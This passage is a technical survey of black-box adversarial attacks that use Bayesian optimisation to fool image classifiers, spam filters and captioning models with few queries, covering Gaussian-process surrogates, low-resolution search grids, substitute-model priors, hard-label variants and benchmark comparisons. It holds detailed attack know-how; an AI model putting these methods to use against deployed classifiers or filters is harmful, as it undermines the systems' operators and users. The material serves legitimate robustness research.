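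Suppose the attacker has made T queries with results y. Let K be the T × T matrix of kernel values between the queried points, and k(z) the list of kernel values between a new point z and each of them. If the function's mean is zero before any queries, then after them its value at z has a normal distribution with

mean μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

variance σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(z).

The mean is a weighted sum of the results. The variance depends on where the attacker has queried but not on the results. At a queried point, the mean equals the result and the variance is zero.

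Most of these attacks use the Matérn-5/2 kernel,

k(z, z′) = θ₀² · exp(−√5·r) · (1 + √5·r + 5r²/3),

where r is the distance between the two points after dividing each coordinate by a length scale. A long length scale means that the function changes slowly in that coordinate. This kernel assumes functions that can be differentiated twice, whereas the simpler kernel above assumes functions that are smooth to every order.

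### Choosing the next query

An acquisition function gives each untried point a number for how useful a query there would be, and the attacker queries the point with the highest number. Shukla and colleagues use expected improvement, the average amount by which the new result would exceed the best one so far, counting a worse result as zero:

EI(z) = (μ(z) − best)·Φ(u) + σ(z)·φ(u), with u = (μ(z) − best) ÷ σ(z).

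Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The first term is larger at points with a high predicted value, and the second is larger where the prediction is uncertain.

Other common choices are the probability of improvement, Φ(u), and the upper confidence bound, μ(z) + κσ(z), where a larger κ puts more weight on uncertainty. Entropy-based methods pick the query that is expected to give the most information about where the maximum lies.

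Suppose the perturbation depends on one number z, which the budget limits to between −1 and 2. The attacker has found f = −1 at z = 0 and f = −0.5 at z = 1, and uses the kernel exp(−(z − z′)²/2). The two results have a correlation of 0.607, and K⁻¹y is (−1.102, 0.169). The kernel values between z = 2 and the two queried points are 0.135 and 0.607, so the mean at z = 2 is 0.135 × (−1.102) + 0.607 × 0.169 = −0.05.

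| Quantity | z = −1 | z = 0.5 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | −0.65 | −0.82 | −0.05 |
| Standard deviation | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Expected improvement | 0.23 | 0.002 | 0.58 |
| Probability of improvement | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Upper confidence bound, κ = 2 | 0.83 | −0.47 | 1.43 |

All three acquisition functions pick z = 2. The points at −1 and 2 are equally uncertain, but the results rose from z = 0 to z = 1, so the model predicts a higher value at 2. A query between the two earlier ones would gain almost nothing because the model already predicts a low value there with little uncertainty. If the query at z = 2 returns a positive number, the attack has succeeded and stops.

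Without the budget, z = 3 in this example would have an expected improvement of 0.70. This is because the prediction far from both queries returns to the prior mean of zero, which is better than any result the attacker has seen. Ru and colleagues rescale the results before fitting the model so that the prior mean matches the results observed so far. Shukla and colleagues fit a constant mean together with the length scales.

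### Too many inputs

Researchers usually apply Bayesian optimisation to problems with at most about 20 inputs, but Inception-v3 has 268,203. Each query returns a single number, so even if the objective were exactly linear, with one unknown slope per input, 1,000 queries would leave at least 267,203 independent directions unexplored. The acquisition function is also hard to maximise in so large a space. According to Ru and colleagues, the computation needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

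The large distances between perturbations cause a further problem. Two random perturbations that move every colour value up or down by 0.05 differ by 0.1 in about half of their entries, so the Euclidean distance between them is about 37. The kernel in the example gives them a correlation of about 10⁻²⁹¹, so neither result affects the prediction for the other. A length scale close to the typical distance avoids this. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) describes recent work in which suitable length scales made standard Bayesian optimisation competitive on some problems with many inputs, although its success depends on the problem and on the length scales' starting values.

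Searching raw images is inefficient, but it can work. In *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024) ran ordinary Bayesian optimisation in the full input space of Inception-v3 and fooled the network on 89.2% of images within 1,000 queries. Using a smaller search space raised this to 94.1%.

### Spam filters and procedural noise

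The first attacks of this kind avoided the difficulty by working on small problems. In *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers*, Suya, Tian and colleagues (2017) attacked spam filters that represent an email by 57 numbers. Their attack used only the 55 continuous ones. It minimised the filter's probability for "spam" subject to a limit on the ℓ1 size of the change, chose queries by the upper confidence bound, and stopped when the label flipped.

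The attack maximises the acquisition function with DIRECT, a method that repeatedly divides the search space into smaller boxes. DIRECT normally starts from the middle of the space, which may lie far outside a small budget, so the attack centres the search on the original email. Against a neural network with an ℓ1 budget of 10, the attack took 16 queries on average, compared with over 400 for random changes of almost the full permitted size.

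*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) describes an attack on ImageNet classifiers that searches over only four numbers. These control a pattern made with Perlin noise, a method film-makers use to generate textures such as clouds. Two set the width and height of the pattern's features, one sets how many layers of finer detail to add, and the last is the frequency of a sine function that turns the smooth noise into sharp bands. The attack then limits the pattern to 16 colour levels and adds it to the image.

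On Inception-v3, Bayesian optimisation found a successful pattern for 91.6% of images within 100 queries per image. Raising the limit to 1,000 increased this only to 92.8%, so the remaining images probably have no adversarial example among these patterns. Random choices of the four numbers also reached 91.6% within 1,000 queries, so most of the attack's success came from the noise itself, and the optimisation mainly reduced the number of queries needed.

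Co and colleagues also looked for one pattern that fools the network on many images. They maximised the share of a training set that the network misclassified, which an attacker can compute from labels alone. Patterns chosen with as few as 50 images gave error rates of 70% to 73% on 5,000 new ones. However, the network already misclassified 22.3% of the unaltered images, and about one in 50 random patterns did as well as the chosen ones.

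### Searching a small grid

Shukla and colleagues search for a low-resolution perturbation and enlarge it to the size of the image. An 18 × 18 grid with three colour channels has 972 values, compared with 150,528 for a 224 × 224 image. Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies each grid value into a block of about 12 × 12 pixels.

The justification for changing a block of pixels together is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients as well as similar colours. The attacker loses nothing if the gradients in a block agree, but wastes part of the perturbation budget if they disagree. In the four-input classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5), suppose the attacker must change the first two inputs by the same amount, and likewise the last two. The first pair then has a combined weight of only 1, and the last pair has no effect because its weights cancel. The attacker has two numbers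 to find instead of four, but reaching the boundary takes an ℓ∞ change of 0.4 instead of 0.1. On ImageNet images, the grid has to reduce the number of inputs enough to make up for such losses.

The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Draw five small perturbations at random, with every grid value from a standard normal distribution.
2. Enlarge each one, clip it to the budget, add it to the image and query the network. Record the small perturbation and the value of f.
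3. Fit the Gaussian process to these results, including the length scales of its kernel.
4. Use L-BFGS to find the small perturbation with the highest expected improvement. This takes no queries, because it involves only the model.
5. Enlarge, clip and add this perturbation, then query the network.
6. If f is above zero, stop with an adversarial example. Otherwise add the result to the data, update the model and return to step 4 until the queries run out.

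With the ImageNet budget of 0.05, about 96% of standard normal values lie outside the permitted range, so after clipping, the starting perturbations move almost every block up or down by the full budget.

Shukla and colleagues compared methods for enlarging low-resolution perturbations on 1,000 MNIST images, with a perturbation budget of 0.2. Nearest-neighbour copying did better than the smoother bilinear and bicubic methods. They also tried two kinds of autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. In these tests they searched for numbers that the autoencoder would turn into a complete altered image instead of a perturbation. The variational autoencoder, whose compressed numbers follow a set probability distribution, did about as well as nearest-neighbour copying, and the plain autoencoder did worse. Copying has the advantage of needing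 no training data.

They then varied the number of grid values from 9 to 784, the full size of an MNIST image. Smaller grids generally gave higher success rates than the full size, but a grid of 9 values was too coarse to contain many adversarial examples. For ImageNet, they chose among ten grids of 48 to 972 values, using a separate set of images. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were much easier to fool when the three colours could change independently, but this made little difference for Inception-v3.

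The choice of acquisition function also made little difference. The probability of improvement, the upper confidence bound and even the posterior mean alone worked as well as expected improvement. On each of three ImageNet networks, the median successful attack ended at the sixth query, the first one chosen using the model. The printed procedure doesn't test the five starting perturbations for success, so some of them may already have fooled the network. Five results give little information about a function of several hundred inputs, and the blocky patterns probably account for many of the successes.

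### When only the label comes back

The hard-label version of the attack gives stronger evidence of how much the search space matters. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2020) sets the objective to 0 when the label is wrong and −1 when it is correct. Every failed query therefore returns −1, however close the perturbation came to changing the label. The surrogate model's uncertainty still falls near points already tried, so the search moves to unexplored parts of the space.

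For ℓ2 budgets, the attack replaces the grid of blocks with low-frequency Fourier waves, which are patterns of light and dark that vary slowly across the image. The attacker searches for the strength of each wave. The Fourier transform preserves Euclidean length, so a perturbation within the ℓ2 budget in the small search space stays within it when enlarged to the full image. Nearest-neighbour copying likewise keeps perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget. The table gives success rates on ResNet-50 with a limit of 1,000 queries.

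| Search space | ℓ∞ budget 0.05 | ℓ2 budget 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of blocks | 67.48% | 59.54% |
| Low-frequency waves | 59.16% | 66.67% |
| Random directions | not given | 33.33% |

Each enlargement method does best in the norm it preserves. The random directions used the same optimiser and nearly the same number of dimensions as the waves but succeeded half as often, so the smoothness of the patterns matters as well as the size of the space. The ℓ2 budget of 20 is generous, at about 65 times DeepFool's median perturbation on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

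### Learning the grid size

A grid size that works well for one image may work badly for another. Ru and colleagues attacked five CIFAR-10 images with grids from 6 × 6 to 18 × 18, and the most successful size differed between images. For one picture of an aeroplane, the fastest size also depended on the target class. Trying several sizes on every image would waste queries, so Ru and colleagues use the results already collected to choose one.

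They compare grid sizes by marginal likelihood, the probability density that a model assigns to the observed results. For a Gaussian process with mean zero, its logarithm is

−½·yᵀK⁻¹y − ½·log(det K) − (T/2)·log(2π).

The first term penalises a model under which the results are unlikely, and the second penalises a flexible model, which spreads its probability over many possible results. In the one-dimensional example, the results −1 and −0.5 have a density of 0.12 under a length scale of 1. With a length scale near zero, the two values are unrelated and the density is 0.085. With a length scale of 10, the density is 0.000004, because points this close together should then have nearly equal values. The likelihood is therefore higher for a model between the two extremes.

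To apply this to grid sizes, every 40 queries the attack shrinks all past perturbations to each candidate size, fits a separate Gaussian process to each version and keeps the size with the highest likelihood. This uses extra computation but no extra queries. The comparison is approximate because a coarse grid can't reproduce every perturbation that came from a finer one, and because Ru and colleagues use the best-fitting length scales instead of averaging over all possible ones.

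### Splitting the grid into groups

Even a reduced grid of 14 × 14 in three colours has 588 values, which is a large number for a Gaussian process. Ru and colleagues' second method divides them into 12 groups of 49 and assumes that the objective is a sum of 12 functions, each depending on one group. The kernel is then a sum of 12 kernels, one for each group.

This makes the next query easier to choose, because the attack can maximise the acquisition function separately in each group and combine the answers. If each input had 10 possible values, six inputs would have a million combinations, but two groups of three would have only 2,000 in total. The assumption also lets the attacker learn about one group from a query that changes all of them.

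A linear objective satisfies the assumption exactly, however the attacker forms the groups. The assumption should also be roughly right for networks, to the extent that they behave almost linearly within the perturbation budget. It fails where the effect of one block depends on a block in another group. The attack can't test every possible grouping, so every 40 queries it draws 20 groupings at random and keeps the one with the highest marginal likelihood. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, this gave a success rate of 94%, compared with 87% for grouping the values by how much they had recently changed.

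Ru and colleagues tested their methods on targeted attacks, using the upper confidence bound as the acquisition function and bilinear interpolation for enlargement. They limited attacks to 1,000 queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on ImageNet.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian process, fixed grid | 82% | 72% | 16% |
| One Gaussian process, learned grid size | 98% | 87% | 32% |
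| Sum over groups, fixed grid | 97% | 87% | 60% |

The groups helped most on ImageNet, where the fixed grid had 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 values in 27 groups. The ImageNet figures come from only 50 attacks, so 60% means 30 successes and 16% means 8.

All these methods become slow as results accumulate. Fitting a standard Gaussian process involves inverting the matrix K, and the work grows with the cube of the number of queries, so 1,000 queries take about 1,000 times as much computation per fit as 100. Co and colleagues used an approximation called a sparse Gaussian process to reduce this computation. Ru and colleagues recommend their attack when a query costs the attacker much more than the computation does.

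### A substitute network as the starting guess

A prior mean of zero ignores what an attacker may already know about similar networks. The method of Cheng and colleagues, P-BO (prior-guided Bayesian optimisation), starts from a substitute network that the attacker can fully inspect. Let f′ be the objective computed on the substitute. P-BO uses f′ as the prior mean, so the posterior mean becomes

μ(z) = f′(z) + k(z)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − y′),

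where y′ lists the substitute's values at the queried points. The variance doesn't change. In effect, the Gaussian process models only the difference between the two networks.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the substitute gives −0.9 at z = 0 and −0.4 at z = 1, both 0.1 too high. If it gives 0.2 at z = 2 and −1.3 at z = −1, the model corrects these values to 0.15 and −1.35. Using the substitute raises the expected improvement at z = 2 from 0.58 to 0.73 and lowers it at z = −1 from 0.23 to 0.05, which makes z = 2 a much clearer choice.

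Ordinary transfer attacks also use a substitute model, but they can't correct its errors. Some earlier query attacks used only the substitute's gradient at the current image, which describes the substitute only near that image, whereas P-BO uses the substitute's values over the whole permitted region.

Cheng and colleagues analyse the method through its regret, the gap between the highest possible value of f and the value at each query. Let R be the sum of these gaps over T queries. The best query's gap can't exceed the average, R/T. They proved that

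R ≤ ‖f − f′‖ₖ · √(8Tγ ÷ log(1 + σ⁻²)).

Here γ is the most information that T queries could provide about f, and σ² is the model's assumed noise variance for the results. The norm ‖·‖ₖ measures how large and irregular a function is under the kernel k. For ordinary Bayesian optimisation, ‖f‖ₖ replaces ‖f − f′‖ₖ. The proof sets the weight on uncertainty in the upper confidence bound equal to ‖f − f′‖ₖ, a value that a real attacker doesn't know.

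The bound improves when the substitute f′ is close to the target f, but can get worse when it isn't. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so if f and f′ are unrelated linear functions of equal size, their difference is about 1.41 times as large as f, and the bound is worse than it would be with no substitute.

As a safeguard, P-BO uses λf′ as the prior mean and adjusts the weight λ. With the best possible λ,

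‖f − λf′‖ₖ² = ‖f‖ₖ² − ⟨f, f′⟩ₖ² ÷ ‖f′‖ₖ²,

where ⟨f, f′⟩ₖ is the inner product that belongs to the norm. This is never larger than ‖f‖ₖ². For example, if f and f′ have size 1 and the cosine between them is 0.3, the best λ is 0.3 and leaves a difference of 0.95, while λ = 1 leaves 1.18. An attacker can't compute the best λ without knowing f. P-BO estimates it by marginal likelihood, in the same way as the length scales, so the guarantee applies only as far as the estimate is accurate.

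The experiments show that the weight matters. The table gives success rates within 1,000 queries on three ImageNet networks, with ResNet-152 as the substitute.

| Target and search space | No substitute | λ = 1 | λ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, all inputs | 89.2% | 60.8% | 91.4% |
| Inception-v3, reduced | 94.1% | 85.4% | 94.4% |
| MobileNet-v2, all inputs | 97.8% | 78.7% | 98.7% |
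| MobileNet-v2, reduced | 98.2% | 86.8% | 98.8% |
| Vision transformer, all inputs | 77.5% | 43.9% | 83.6% |
| Vision transformer, reduced | 86.7% | 67.5% | 88.2% |

Trusting the substitute fully, with a fixed weight of 1, did serious harm that estimating the weight prevented, although the fixed weight also worked well on CIFAR-10. By the fifth round, the estimated weight averaged about 0.4 on ImageNet and 0.8 on CIFAR-10. Among the ImageNet networks, it was lowest for the vision transformer, whose design differs most from the substitute's.

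Cheng and colleagues used an adversarially trained substitute to attack adversarially trained targets, because an ordinary substitute is of little use against them. They also attacked three image-captioning models, using a fourth as the substitute, and counted an attack as successful when the caption no longer mentioned the main object. P-BO succeeded on 91% to 97% of 120 images, compared with 46% to 79% without a substitute.

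### Local search with an inferred gradient

Another way to handle many inputs is to search near the current point instead of modelling the whole permitted region. A Gaussian process makes this possible because the derivative of a normally distributed function is also normally distributed, so the attacker can infer a gradient and its uncertainty from function values alone. In the one-dimensional example, the two results give an estimated slope at z = 1 of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.65, so the function is probably rising there but could be nearly flat.

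Suwandi and Yin's method, GRAPE (gradient refinement and progress-aware exploitation), alternates between improving this estimate and moving to a new point. Its formulas are for minimising a function, so an attacker would apply them to the margin.

In the first stage, GRAPE spends five queries on reducing the uncertainty of the gradient at the current point x. It chooses each query point z to maximise

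‖∇ₓk(x, z)‖² ÷ (k(z, z) + σ²),

where k is now the covariance that remains after all the queries so far and σ² is the variance of the noise in the results. This is exactly the amount by which a query at z will reduce the total variance of the gradient's entries. The attacker can compute it beforehand because the variance of a Gaussian process doesn't depend on the answers.

The second stage chooses a direction. An earlier method, MPD, picks the direction most likely to lead downhill, which can favour a safe but tiny gain. Suwandi and Yin compare a direction whose slope has mean −2 and standard deviation 1 with another whose slope has mean −0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. Both have a 97.7% chance of leading downhill, but the first descends ten times as fast. GRAPE scores each direction by its expected rate of descent, assuming that it does descend:

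σᵥ·(φ(u) ÷ Φ(−u) − u), with u = μᵥ ÷ σᵥ,

where μᵥ and σᵥ are the mean and standard deviation of the slope in direction v. The two directions score 2.05 and 0.21. GRAPE takes a step in the best direction, adds the result to the data and chooses again, for up to 30 steps. It returns to the first stage earlier if the best score becomes very small.

The score does not account for how likely a direction is to lead uphill. A direction with an average slope of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 scores 2.39, more than the nearly certain descent above, although it is as likely to go up as down. Suwandi and Yin regard this as useful exploration while the gradient is still uncertain, and the first stage is meant to reduce that uncertainty. They proved that the chosen direction approaches the true direction of steepest descent as the uncertainty disappears, provided that the estimated gradient approaches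 the true one.

The GRAPE experiments did not reduce the search space, which had 784 inputs for MNIST and 1,024 for CIFAR-10. GRAPE needed fewer queries than the eight other methods, including MPD and a method that also estimates curvature. The perturbation budget for CIFAR-10 was 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255, and none of the other methods searched a small grid of image blocks. The results therefore show that local search beats global search over the same raw inputs, but not that it beats the attacks of Shukla or Ru and colleagues.

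### Text and graphs

A Gaussian process needs only a kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are, so the inputs don't have to be lists of continuous numbers. For text, similarity could decrease as the number of differing words increases, and the attacker would search over word substitutions instead of small changes to pixels. Cheng and colleagues cite Bayesian optimisation attacks on discrete sequences such as text (Lee and colleagues, 2022) and on graph classifiers (Wan and colleagues, 2021).

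## How many queries an attack needs

To test whether Bayesian optimisation needs fewer queries, researchers compare it with other black-box attacks under a query budget, the largest number of inputs the attacker may submit for each image. An attack fails if it hasn't changed the label within this budget. The success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds, usually excluding images that the network already misclassifies. Papers also report the average and median number of queries, usually for successful attacks only.

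### Averages that leave out failures

Averaging query counts over successes alone can make a weaker attack look more efficient. Suppose two attacks have a budget of 200 queries for each of the same ten images. Attack A fools five images after 10 queries each and fails on the rest. Attack B fools the same five just as quickly, and four more after 160 queries each. The average is 10 queries for A and about 77 for B, even though B fools more images.

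| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Average queries, successes only | 10 | 77 |
| Median queries, successes only | 10 | 10 |
| Average queries, failures counted as 200 | 105 | 89 |

Attack B does at least as well on every image, yet its average query count over successes is nearly eight times as high. Counting each failure as the full query budget ranks the two attacks correctly. Tariolle and Yger (2026) use this average in *Opportunistic Target Selection* and call it a censored mean. It still underestimates how many queries the failed images would need, since an image that withstands 200 queries might withstand 20,000.

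The median can also mislead. In one of their tests, a change to an attack raised its success rate from 85% to 98% but also raised its median from 335 iterations to 756. The median rose because it now included images that the attack had previously failed to fool and that took many iterations.

### The rival attacks

Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimates the gradient by adding a small random pattern to the image, multiplying the pattern by the resulting change in the loss, and averaging the products over many patterns. In the four-input classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5), the pattern (1, −1, 1, 1) changes the score at a rate of 3, which gives the estimate (3, −3, 3, 3), where the last sign is wrong. Averaging over all 16 patterns of ±1 would give the weights exactly, but an image has far too many patterns to try.

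Bandits builds on NES by assuming that the gradient changes little from one step to the next, which lets the attacker reuse earlier estimates. It also assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, which leaves fewer values to estimate.

Parsimonious moves each block of pixels up or down by the full perturbation budget, then uses local search, rather than an estimated gradient, to find blocks whose direction it should reverse.

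Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if it improves the objective. The squares shrink as the attack goes on.

### 200 queries on ImageNet

Shukla and colleagues compared their score-based attack with the first three of these methods on 10,000 ImageNet images, allowing ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.05 and at most 200 queries per image. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with the last column calculated from the other two.

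| Attack | Success rate | Average queries, successes only | Average, failures counted as 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 15.20% | 152 | 193 |
| Bandits | 56.59% | 44 | 112 |
| Parsimonious | 72.26% | 79 | 113 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 74.16% | 17 | 64 |

Counting only successful attacks, Bayesian optimisation used 78% fewer queries than Parsimonious. Counting failures as well, it used 43% fewer. The small query budget put NES at a disadvantage because it submitted queries in batches of 100, so every successful attack took either 100 or 200 queries.

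The advantage of Bayesian optimisation varied between networks. On Inception-v3, it succeeded on 81.60% of images and Parsimonious on 70.75%. On VGG-16, it was barely ahead of Bandits, with 62.95% against 62.10%. Counting failed attacks, it averaged 88 queries on VGG-16 and Bandits averaged 104.

Beyond 1,000 queries, Parsimonious and Bandits succeeded more often than Bayesian optimisation. One likely reason is that the Bayesian attack searches on a fixed grid. If no adversarial example for an image fits on that grid, the attack can't find one, even with more queries.

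### 1,000 queries, with and without a substitute

Ru and colleagues report that their attack matches the success rates of earlier black-box attacks with two to five times fewer queries. Cheng and colleagues later implemented and tested the simplest version of Ru's attack, which uses one Gaussian process. They also tested their own attack, P-BO, which uses a substitute network. P-RGF also has a substitute network, but uses only its gradient to improve a gradient estimate. The averages cover attacks that succeeded within 1,000 queries. On ImageNet, P-RGF and the two Bayesian attacks searched a reduced space.

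| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50: success | Average queries | ImageNet, Inception-v3: success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 79.9% | 353 | 53.6% | 348 |
| Square Attack | 94.2% | 206 | 76.8% | 194 |
| P-RGF | 98.4% | 55 | 80.1% | 194 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 99.6% | 83 | 94.1% | 104 |
| P-BO | 100.0% | 15 | 94.4% | 81 |

Without a substitute model, Bayesian optimisation needed about 2 to 4 times fewer queries than NES and Square Attack, consistent with Ru and colleagues' results. On CIFAR-10, a good substitute saved more queries than the Gaussian process did, since even P-RGF used fewer queries on average than Bayesian optimisation alone.

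P-BO begins with ten random queries, and its median on CIFAR-10 was 11 queries. At least half of its successes therefore came by the first query that used the substitute model. On these images, P-BO behaves much like an ordinary transfer attack with ten queries added at the start. With an adversarially trained substitute, which resembles ordinary networks less, the average on the same target rose from 15 queries to 66.

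Targeted attacks require more searching than untargeted ones. Cheng and colleagues tried to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 images misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes. Against ResNet-50, P-BO succeeded in 98.7% of these trials with 34 queries on average, compared with 82.7% and 223 queries without a substitute model.

### Local search over raw pixels

GRAPE, the 2026 local search by Suwandi and Yin, needed an average of 216 queries on MNIST and 341 on CIFAR-10. The eight other methods needed 5.4 times as many on average over the two datasets. In these figures, a failed attack counts as using the full budget of 2,000 queries on MNIST or 4,000 on CIFAR-10.

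The 5.4-fold figure depends on which eight methods GRAPE was compared with. They include random search, which needed more than nine times as many queries as GRAPE. The next best method, which also estimates curvature, needed 3.3 times as many. The comparison left out specialised attacks such as Square Attack and Parsimonious.

Step size may also explain part of the result. GRAPE's steps were a tenth of the diameter of the search space, while those of MPD, the method it builds on, were a hundredth. With the smaller step, GRAPE's average on MNIST rose from 216 queries to 392, still well below MPD's 827. GRAPE's rule for choosing a direction matters more than the queries it uses to refine its gradient estimate. Replacing those queries with random ones raised the average from 216 to 371.

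### When the network returns only a label

A hard-label attacker's objective is flat except at the decision boundary. Small changes to an image normally leave its label the same, so every slope that NES measures is zero.

Shukla and colleagues compared their hard-label attack with OPT and Sign-OPT. The model in their attack can only steer new queries away from failed ones. OPT searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest, and Sign-OPT is a version of OPT that needs fewer queries. The table gives success rates within 1,000 queries under ℓ∞ perturbation limits of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for the other two datasets.

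| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 2.91% | 12.55% | 5.73% |
| Sign-OPT | 7.02% | 31.87% | 10.31% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 90.35% | 70.38% | 67.48% |

Successful Bayesian attacks took 28 to 76 queries on average. Sign-OPT needed five times the query budget to reach the same success rate on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST neither competing method reached it within 50,000 queries. Targeted attacks were harder for every method. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with the perturbation budget doubled to 0.1, Bayesian optimisation had a success rate of 48.93%, compared with 3.50% for Sign-OPT.

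The gap in query counts is partly because the competing attacks, like most hard-label attacks, start with a large perturbation that already causes a misclassification and then shrink it. They use most of their queries to get it below the size limit. The Bayesian attack stays within the limit from the start and stops at its first success.

Zhang and Yu (2023), in *BO-DBA*, give the Gaussian process something better to learn from. They replace the label with a distance:

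1. Choose a small set of numbers, turn them into an image-sized pattern and scale the pattern to length 1. This gives a direction.
2. Move away from the original image along that direction in equal steps until the label changes.
3. Halve the last interval repeatedly to locate the boundary more exactly.
4. Record the distance, update the model and use expected improvement to choose the next direction.

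In the four-input classifier, the direction (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.2. An attacker moving in steps of 0.15 gets the correct label at 0.15 and a wrong one at 0.30. Halving the interval between them three times places the boundary between 0.188 and 0.206. Increasing only the fourth input reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.8. The labels near the original input are the same in both directions, but the model can use the distances to rank the first direction above the second.

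The drawback is that measuring one distance takes several queries, five in this example. Zhang and Yu compared their attack, BO-DBA, with score-based Bayesian attacks at 300 queries and an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. When three numbers controlled a Perlin noise pattern, BO-DBA succeeded on 84% of images and the score-based attack on 89%. With 48 numbers to choose, the rates were 29% and 51%. BO-DBA did worse because it ran out of queries before it had measured enough directions.

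BO-DBA keeps shrinking the perturbation after its first success. In the test with Perlin noise, the closest half of its adversarial examples had an average Euclidean distance of 4.88, against 17.21 for the score-based attack. Zhang and Yu also report that it converges within 200 queries, whereas earlier hard-label attacks need over 15,000 for equally small perturbations. They take the 15,000 figure from the paper on HopSkipJump, a competing attack that estimates gradients at the boundary. In their own plots, which end at 1,000 queries, BO-DBA's perturbations were smaller throughout.

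### How much credit does the Gaussian process deserve?

The median successful attack in the 200-query ImageNet test ended right after the five random starting queries. This suggests that much of the success credited to the Gaussian process comes from the coarse search space. A direct test would search the same grid at random with the same query budget, but several experiments give indirect evidence.

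On ResNet-50, the hard-label attack succeeded on 67.48% of images, although its surrogate model could do little more than spread the queries out. The score-based attack reached 74.16% with a fifth of the query budget, so the scores did not add much there. On Inception-v3, the hard-label attack succeeded on 44.29% of images and the score-based attack on 81.60%, so the scores clearly helped.

Shukla and colleagues also ran Sign-OPT in the space of low-frequency waves that their hard-label attack searches for ℓ2 budgets. This separates the effect of the space from that of the optimiser. The table gives success rates within 1,000 queries at an ℓ2 budget of 20.

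| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | Average queries, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT, all inputs | 43.51% | 22.78% | 60.63% | 838–858 |
| Sign-OPT, waves | 55.97% | 34.79% | 70.81% | 903–917 |
| Bayesian optimisation, waves | 66.67% | 39.92% | 71.99% | 49–69 |

Switching to waves accounts for 54% to 90% of the gain in success rate over ordinary Sign-OPT. At the stricter perturbation budget of 5, it accounts for none of the gain on Inception-v3 and 38% on VGG-16. The choice of search space therefore matters most when large perturbations are allowed. Bayesian optimisation uses far fewer queries in either case.

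The type of pattern also affects how often an attack succeeds when the optimiser stays the same. Zhang and Yu ran BO-DBA with six ways of turning a few numbers into a perturbation. Success rates ranged from 26% for smooth bicubic enlargement to 87% for Perlin noise.

The number of queries that Bayesian optimisation saves over random search varies between studies. In the Perlin noise attack by Co and colleagues, random search needed ten times the query budget to match Bayesian optimisation. Over the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, Suwandi and Yin found that random search needed 3,222 queries and plain Bayesian optimisation 2,563, so the Gaussian process saved only a fifth of the queries. Square Attack, a random search with a well-chosen type of pattern, matched Bayesian optimisation on MobileNet-v2 in tests by Cheng and colleagues. Both succeeded on about 98% of images, with averages of 95 and 102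 queries.

A coarse search space may make up for a lack of access to the scores. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, GRAPE averaged 216 queries over raw pixels with full access to the scores. The hard-label attack's average in the same setting was between about 120 and 220 queries, if each failure is counted as 1,000 to 2,000 queries. The two attacks were tested on different networks, so this comparison is only rough.

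Cheng and colleagues tested P-BO without learning from the target model's outputs, using only the substitute model to choose queries. On Inception-v3, the success rate fell from 94.4% to 39.8%. The average number of queries per successful attack also fell, from 81 to 55, but if each failure is counted as 1,000 queries, the average rises from 132 to 624.

### Choosing a target early

Some score-based attacks waste queries because they only lower the probability of the correct class. If that probability falls from 60% to 35%, the label changes when all of the difference goes to a class that had 15%, but not when the difference is spread over hundreds of classes. Tariolle and Yger call this class drift.

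Their remedy is to run the attack untargeted for a few iterations, then target whichever wrong class scores highest for the rest of the attack. They tested it on five ordinary ImageNet classifiers with 100 images each, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and up to 10,000 iterations. SimBA, one of the attacks, tries changes from a fixed list and keeps those that lower the probability of the correct class. They ran Square Attack with the cross-entropy loss instead of its usual margin loss.

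| Attack | ResNet-50, untargeted | ResNet-50, early target | Five networks, untargeted | Five networks, early target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 43% | 70% | 67% | 75% |
| Square Attack, cross-entropy | 81% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| Bandits | 25% | 24% | 37% | 34% |

The choice of target class is critical. With a random target on ResNet-50, SimBA's success rate fell to 14% and Square Attack's to 53%. The timing of the switch, between iterations 5 and 500, made no significant difference. Choosing the wrong class that scored highest on the unaltered image worked almost as well.

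Early targeting did not help Square Attack with its usual margin loss. The attack succeeded on 98.7% of images with or without an early target. The margin already compares the correct class with the highest-scoring other class at every step. The Bayesian attack of Shukla and colleagues also maximises a margin when scores are available, so early targeting would probably not help it either.

### Defended networks

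All of these attacks succeed less often against adversarially trained networks. On one such CIFAR-10 network, Cheng and colleagues measured success rates of 13.2% for Square Attack, 26.1% for Bayesian optimisation and 36.2% for P-BO, again within 1,000 queries. Successful attacks averaged 27 queries with P-BO and 232 with Bayesian optimisation without a substitute.

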